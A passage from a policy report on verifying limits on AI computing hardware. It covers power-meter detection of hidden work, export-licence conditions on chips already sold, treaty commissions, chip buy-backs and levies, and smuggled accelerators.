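The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, which assumes that everything favours the owner at once, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity and hidden work comes to 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations is twice that for 16-bit ones. In a test, the researchers matched the energy of an honest and a dishonest run and hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

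The limit on hidden work falls to 34% if the regulator can re-run the declared work on similar hardware and knows the original chip's clock speed, which nobody yet has a practical way to measure from outside. It drops to about 7% if the regulator also assumes that the hidden work is realistic AI computation rather than multiplication by zero, and to 5.9% with better knowledge of the chip's idle power. If this result from single A100s held for a whole building, 5.9% would be equivalent to almost 3,000 chips at the 50,000-chip site. A treaty that relied on energy totals alone would miss very large violations.

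### What regulators could install, and when

None of the treaty proposals is ready to withstand a determined opponent. Limits on network bandwidth may be the closest to ready, since Scher and Thiergart think they would need only minor changes to existing technology. Cankaya and colleagues have only a design and a slow software simulation of their gateway so far, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. A full-size site would need many more of the same components than the demonstration.

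A more ambitious proposal puts a secure processor beside each accelerator, where it could inspect the chip's memory or control its connections. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that one necessary software tool, which translates a chip's programs into a checkable description, would take about four person-years to develop. Power sensors are simpler to build, but Baker and colleagues list several things they still need, including better models of how much power each kind of work should use and secure clusters for re-running samples. These estimates cover development but not the cost of equipping and staffing hundreds of sites.

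Meters, cameras and gateways also need their own keys for signing readings and checking firmware updates. The regulator can make these keys post-quantum from the start. An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 3.3 kilobytes, far larger than one power reading, but a meter could hash a minute's readings together and sign them once.

### One large site or many small ones

Mixed halls are a particular problem for legacy accelerators, because a change in one kind of chip can conceal a change in another. Suppose the 70 MW site contains both H100s and GB200s. If the owner sold 5,000 H100s, the site would need 7 MW less, but adding 4,000 GB200s at 960 watts would use about the same amount. The meter reading would stay about the same, even though the H100s were gone and the site's computing power had risen by the equivalent of 4,600 H100s. Separate meters for each hall would help if the owner kept old and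 new chips apart.

Owners will object that the measurements expose their business, because a competitor could learn from a power record when a company starts a large training run and how busy its chips are. Faster sensors are more intrusive, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A regulator should therefore collect no more detail than it needs. To detect training, it could take two readings a second where power enters the site, which would reveal much less than millions a second at each chip. The monitoring device could also keep the raw data on site unless it raised an alarm.

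Monitoring also covers only the sites the regulator knows about. The 50,000 H100s in one building need a 70 MW connection and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. If the same chips were spread over 500 sites, with 100 at each, every site would need 140 kW, no more than a large shop might use. The regulator would have to find all 500 sites and pay for a meter, a gateway and visits at each. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly for this reason.

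The method is most useful for a treaty that limits computing at a large declared site, especially if the site has one model of chip and runs it near full power. It suits export controls less well, and it will become less useful for legacy accelerators as they spread to smaller sites. Regulators should start with the biggest sites and take their first readings while most of the legacy accelerators are still there.

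## Applying new rules to chips already sold

Nearly every way of checking an AI chip that has already been sold requires the owner's cooperation, such as completing an inventory, admitting an inspector or providing a place to fit a meter. Many owners agreed to none of this when they bought the chips. An export regulator still has some power over these owners, because US export rules continue to apply to a product after it leaves the country. Treaty parties would have only the powers written into the treaty.

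### What a licence controls after delivery

US export rules apply to a chip wherever it goes. Its owner may need a licence to re-export it, or for an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's accelerators, but the foreign direct product rule extends US control to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore regulate a sale of these chips between two Malaysian companies.

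If the original sale needed a licence, the buyer may have further duties. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the licensing chapter of the regulations, a licence covers only the products, uses and parties in the application. BIS can attach conditions, such as a yearly inventory, and direct some of them at the buyer. The exporter must pass these on in writing and, if the licence requires it, get the buyer's written acknowledgement. A licence generally lasts four years, but this seems to limit only when the exporter may ship, since nothing in the chapter frees the buyer from the conditions when it expires.

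BIS already attaches demanding conditions to some sales. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case. Exporters must arrange independent testing in the United States and safeguards against unauthorised remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS could also write a sunset date and a duty to admit inspectors into these licences.

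BIS may also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. This gives it strong control over chips that have not arrived, because it can stop a shipment or order a ship to unload at its next port. The provision does not mention recalling goods after delivery. If BIS added an inspection requirement to a licence after some chips had been delivered, a buyer awaiting more would probably accept it. A buyer who already had the whole order could argue that BIS was changing the terms of a completed sale.

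A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day BIS issued it. If a company promised to keep 10,000 chips in Singapore while planning to send 4,000 to China, it never had permission to receive any of them. General Prohibition Ten then bars anyone who knows of the violation from buying, moving, financing, servicing or using the chips.

Licence conditions could lapse as chips age, because they end when a product becomes eligible for a licence exception or no longer needs a licence. The United States repeatedly raised its performance thresholds for controlled computers in the 1990s as faster machines became common. If it raised the threshold above the H100's performance in 2031, every H100 buyer's promise to admit inspectors would end on the same day. BIS could avoid this by keeping the licence requirement for legacy accelerators, or by having buyers make the same promise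 in their contracts with the manufacturer.

### Owners who agreed to inspections

Under the Validated End-User programme, BIS approves a company in advance, and exporters can then supply it without a licence for each shipment. In return, the company must agree in writing to periodic on-site reviews by US officials and use the products only for civilian purposes (BIS, *Validated End User Program FAQs*). BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that conditions for a data centre could include new security measures and a limit on the computing power it supplied to countries of concern. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* also bars an approved data centre from transferring its chips within the country, except to another of its own approved sites.

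BIS could inspect these companies on the day of a break because they would already have consented. But the programme is voluntary, and conditions on particular products lapse when those products no longer need a licence, as with ordinary licences.

BIS can also withdraw a company's approval, as it did from 31 December 2025 for three chipmaking companies in China, including subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix, both of which then received annual licences. The three companies kept the machines already in their factories but lost their assured access to more. The threat of withdrawal works on a chipmaker that needs new equipment every year, but it is much weaker against a data centre that has finished buying.

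### Chips sold without conditions

Many foreign owners received their chips without a licence. Until 19 November 2026, exporters could generally ship H100s to Malaysia or Singapore without one, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. These owners are not allowed to send the chips to China, but they never agreed to keep an inventory or admit inspectors.

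BIS would struggle to impose such duties now. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Keeping a chip in the same rack, doing the same work for the same customer, is none of these. BIS would probably need new authority from Congress to require inspections of an owner who changes nothing. The Chip Security Act's main duty would leave the same gap.

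BIS can also apply new conditions when chips are resold. The rule it issued in November requires a licence to transfer advanced chips within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with a US headquarters or parent. When a Malaysian cloud company sells its old H100s to a local firm, BIS can make inspections a condition of the sale. Such conditions would cover more old chips as they were resold, provided the sellers applied for licences.

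BIS has been cautious about chips already in use. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters, some of whom had been unsure, that they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre, even one outside China. It added that "bona fide operators" did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, pointed out that BIS had not defined the term. A regulator writing rules for chips already sold should define which operators are covered and give an end date.

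### Data centres that supply Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy accelerators can rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to its rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In November 2026, BIS narrowed that position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

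Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure based on a chip's arithmetic rate. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 eight-chip servers. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing one customer's work among several connected buildings. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

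The rule also applies to chips that exporters have already delivered. If an operator starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence for the new use, even if it had no part in the original sale. A data centre that was supplying them before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS has a stronger legal case for regulating new uses of chips already sold than existing uses, because its rules already treated a change of end use as a transfer. The existing services began while BIS's published opinions allowed them, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about their legal status "significant but contestable". BIS can still put pressure on these operators by threatening to withhold future chips, without first winning that legal argument.

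A similar rule could cover chips already sold. BIS could define running chips in a data centre that refuses inspections as a use that needs a licence, and then deny the licence. The rule would reach any owner who bought, moved or repurposed chips after it took effect, but not one who had refused inspectors from the beginning and changed nothing.

Enforcing rules about use also requires evidence about customers. BIS would look for it in contracts, invoices and company registers, so forgeable attestations would do little to weaken the November rule. Shell companies are a bigger problem, because a Chinese customer may rent chips through a firm that appears to belong to someone else.

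### What a treaty commission could change

Treaty parties that had not prepared for forgeable attestations could amend their treaty, but this is slow. An amendment to START I or New START had to go through the same approval process as the treaty itself, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. New START took ten months from signature to entry into force, and START I took more than three years, partly because the Soviet Union broke up.

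Each treaty also set up a commission of officials from both sides, called the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission under START I and the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START. The commissions discussed compliance disputes in private and could change technical procedures without a new ratification, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. For instance, New START's commission considered each year how many missile test flights the two countries would share data on.

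A commission for a chip treaty could make many practical changes, but it probably could not create a tier for unverified chips, because moving a country's chips into that tier could raise its count by hundreds of thousands and put it over its limit. The original treaty should therefore include the tier and its counting rule.

| Change | How the parties could make it |
|---|---|
| Approve a new seal or a harder timed test | Commission |
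| Add a chip model to the list of legacy accelerators | Commission, if the treaty defines which models belong there |
| Declare that a trigger has occurred | Technical panel, if the treaty gives it that power |
| Create an unverified tier | Amendment |
| Raise the limits to allow for overcounting | Amendment |

Both sides had to agree to any decision in the START commissions, so either could block one. Stop orders are therefore better left to an independent panel.

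### If one side rejects the downgrade

A country can decide on its own to disbelieve an attestation, but it needs the other side's agreement for the legal consequences, such as a higher count. A comparable dispute arose under New START. The United States converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they would no longer count. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible and refused to accept the lower American total. The United States continued to exclude the converted launchers and bombers, and the dispute was still unresolved when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

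Russia's suspension had wider causes, mainly the war in Ukraine. The United States responded gradually, first withholding its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces and later ending notifications about individual missiles and launchers. It said it would stay within the treaty's limits, and it could reverse either step if Russia returned to compliance.

A chip treaty could set out such steps in advance. Suppose country B has a million H100s and its signed usage logs justify counting them as 600,000. After a stop order, country A counts them at full performance, which adds 400,000 to B's total. If B rejects the new count, A could stop sending its own usage logs and then suspend B's inspections of its data centres. After six months, A could claim an extra 400,000 H100-equivalents for itself until B admitted inspectors. This would give B a reason to cooperate but would also increase the total computing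 the treaty allowed. Either country could still withdraw, as parties could with six months' notice under START I and three months' notice under New START.

B may have a legitimate complaint if most of A's accelerators already have post-quantum keys, because B would then bear almost the entire burden of a downgrade and might suspect that A had exaggerated the danger. A could help address these concerns by demonstrating the attack on a test key or offering to pay for some of B's inspections.

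### Buying old chips

The United States has paid another country to give up weapons material before. In 1993 it agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons. By the last shipment in December 2013, Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, for use in reactor fuel. Russia earned about $17 billion, or roughly $850,000 per warhead. American power companies bought the fuel, which at times supplied about a tenth of US electricity, so their payments covered most of the cost.

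A chip buy-back would have no such customers, because a shredded H100 is worth little more than its metal. Buying 2.4 million foreign legacy accelerators at $25,000 each would cost $60 billion. If 1.3 million were left at the end of 2031 and each was worth $2,500, the cost would be about $3.3 billion. Inspections are usually much cheaper, although this depends on how many chips each visit covers. The table assumes two visits a year at $3,000 each.

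| Legacy accelerators at the site | Inspection cost per chip a year | Years before inspections cost as much as buying at $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.60 | More than 4,000 |
| 1,000 | $6 | 417 |
| 100 | $60 | 42 |
| 64 | $94 | 27 |
| 8 | $750 | 3.3 |

A buy-back makes financial sense mainly for owners with only one or two servers. The government should pay only for chips that pass a timed test, or owners will hand in broken ones they would otherwise have thrown away. The government would also have to compete with smugglers. A price of $2,500 a chip might attract few sellers who had a better offer from China, while a much higher price would encourage dealers to collect old chips just to sell them to the government.

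American monitors could watch Russia dilute the uranium, but they could not tell from this how many warheads Russia still had. A buy-back would similarly confirm that some chips were gone, but not how many their owners had kept.

### Trade-ins, destruction credits and vendor support

A manufacturer could accept old accelerators as part payment for new ones, at little cost to the government. But one B200 counts as about 2.6 H100s, so exchanging chips one for one would more than double the owner's computing power. An export regulator might accept that increase if the new chips had secure keys. A treaty that limited computing power could instead allow about 390 B200s for every 1,000 H100s traded in.

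Under a treaty that counts every chip shipped, an owner can lower its total by destroying chips in front of witnesses. An export regulator would have to offer a different incentive, such as faster licensing. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the president. It could promise an answer in 30 days to a company that had destroyed old accelerators in front of an auditor.

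BIS could also make secure chips easier to buy. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed letting companies in certain countries import up to 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or 1,700 if BIS had certified the chip model's security features. BIS could revoke the certificate if the features stopped working. Burga's proposal would have changed a licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS rescinded in November, but BIS could offer similar terms for chips with post-quantum keys. Revoking a certificate would restrict future sales but would not affect chips already delivered.

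Manufacturers can put pressure on owners by refusing repairs and spare parts. At the fault rate Meta recorded, an owner of 1,000 H100s would have about 90 faults a year, and would eventually have to take replacement parts from working servers. Refusing software updates would be less effective, because a chip can keep running existing programs with old drivers. Refusing updates could also expose the owner's customers to hackers, so a manufacturer should keep supplying security fixes even when it withholds parts.

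The strongest penalty for companies still buying accelerators is the loss of new licences. If a buyer or its government blocks a BIS visit to check the buyer before licensing, BIS's rules already require it to take this into account. BIS could go further and refuse the licence automatically. It can also temporarily deny a company export privileges under its *Protective administrative measures* if it expects an imminent violation.

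These penalties do little to deter someone who bought 200 second-hand H100s and plans to buy nothing more. BIS could reach some of these owners through their governments. In the November rule, it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on new chips. That threat would give governments a reason to inspect small owners themselves, but the restrictions could also hurt honest companies in a country where others smuggled chips.

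### Who should pay

Nvidia and AMD chose the keys in their chips from types that NIST approved at the time. Someone who bought an H100 in 2023 had no post-quantum alternative. Inspections would cost a university with 64 old H100s $94 a year per chip, almost 4% of each chip's $2,500 value, while a cloud company with 10,000 would pay less than a dollar per chip. If old chips mostly go to buyers who cannot afford new ones, the poorest owners will pay the most per chip.

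A levy on new accelerators would spread the cost more fairly. Nvidia sells about four million accelerators a year, so a levy of $15 on each, or 0.06% of the price of a $25,000 chip, would raise the $60 million a year needed to inspect foreign chips at many small sites. New buyers would pay for a problem they did not create, but many would be the large companies that had sold their old chips to smaller companies. Regulators could set a higher levy on chips without post-quantum keys to encourage manufacturers to add them.

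Manufacturers will object that foreign customers won't trust an American chip if its conditions can change after the sale, and may buy from Huawei instead. Burga gives a similar warning about broad export bans. The objection is persuasive when BIS changes a licence without notice, but less so when the customer signs a contract with a fixed sunset date and knows from the start what evidence the regulator will want. Buying from Huawei also carries legal risks outside China, since BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules.

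Importing states will object to American inspectors on their territory. Their own officials could do most of the inspections, or both governments could approve a local auditor. Regulators will find it harder to explain why a university in Singapore must open its servers to inspectors when one in Texas does not. An export regulator can reply that the chips in Texas would have to leave the country before anyone could divert them to China, and that exporting them may require a licence. That reply would not justify unequal rules under a treaty limiting computing power, because a chip in Texas can train a forbidden model as easily as one in Singapore. Treaty parties should therefore apply the same rules to chips in every member country.

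### Chips beyond the regulator's reach

Smuggled chips remain subject to US rules, but their owners do not apply for licences, and the Chinese government has no reason to let American officials look for them. Losing vendor support would not change much, since small workshops in Shenzhen already repair banned Nvidia accelerators. BIS also has no practical way to impose conditions on Huawei's accelerators in China.

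A treaty that included China could cover both groups. To encourage owners to declare smuggled chips, the parties could agree not to ask how the chips arrived. The United States would probably complain that this rewarded smuggling, and China might still not want to declare the chips, because each one would count towards its limit. Negotiators could offer a somewhat higher limit in exchange for a declaration that inspectors could check.
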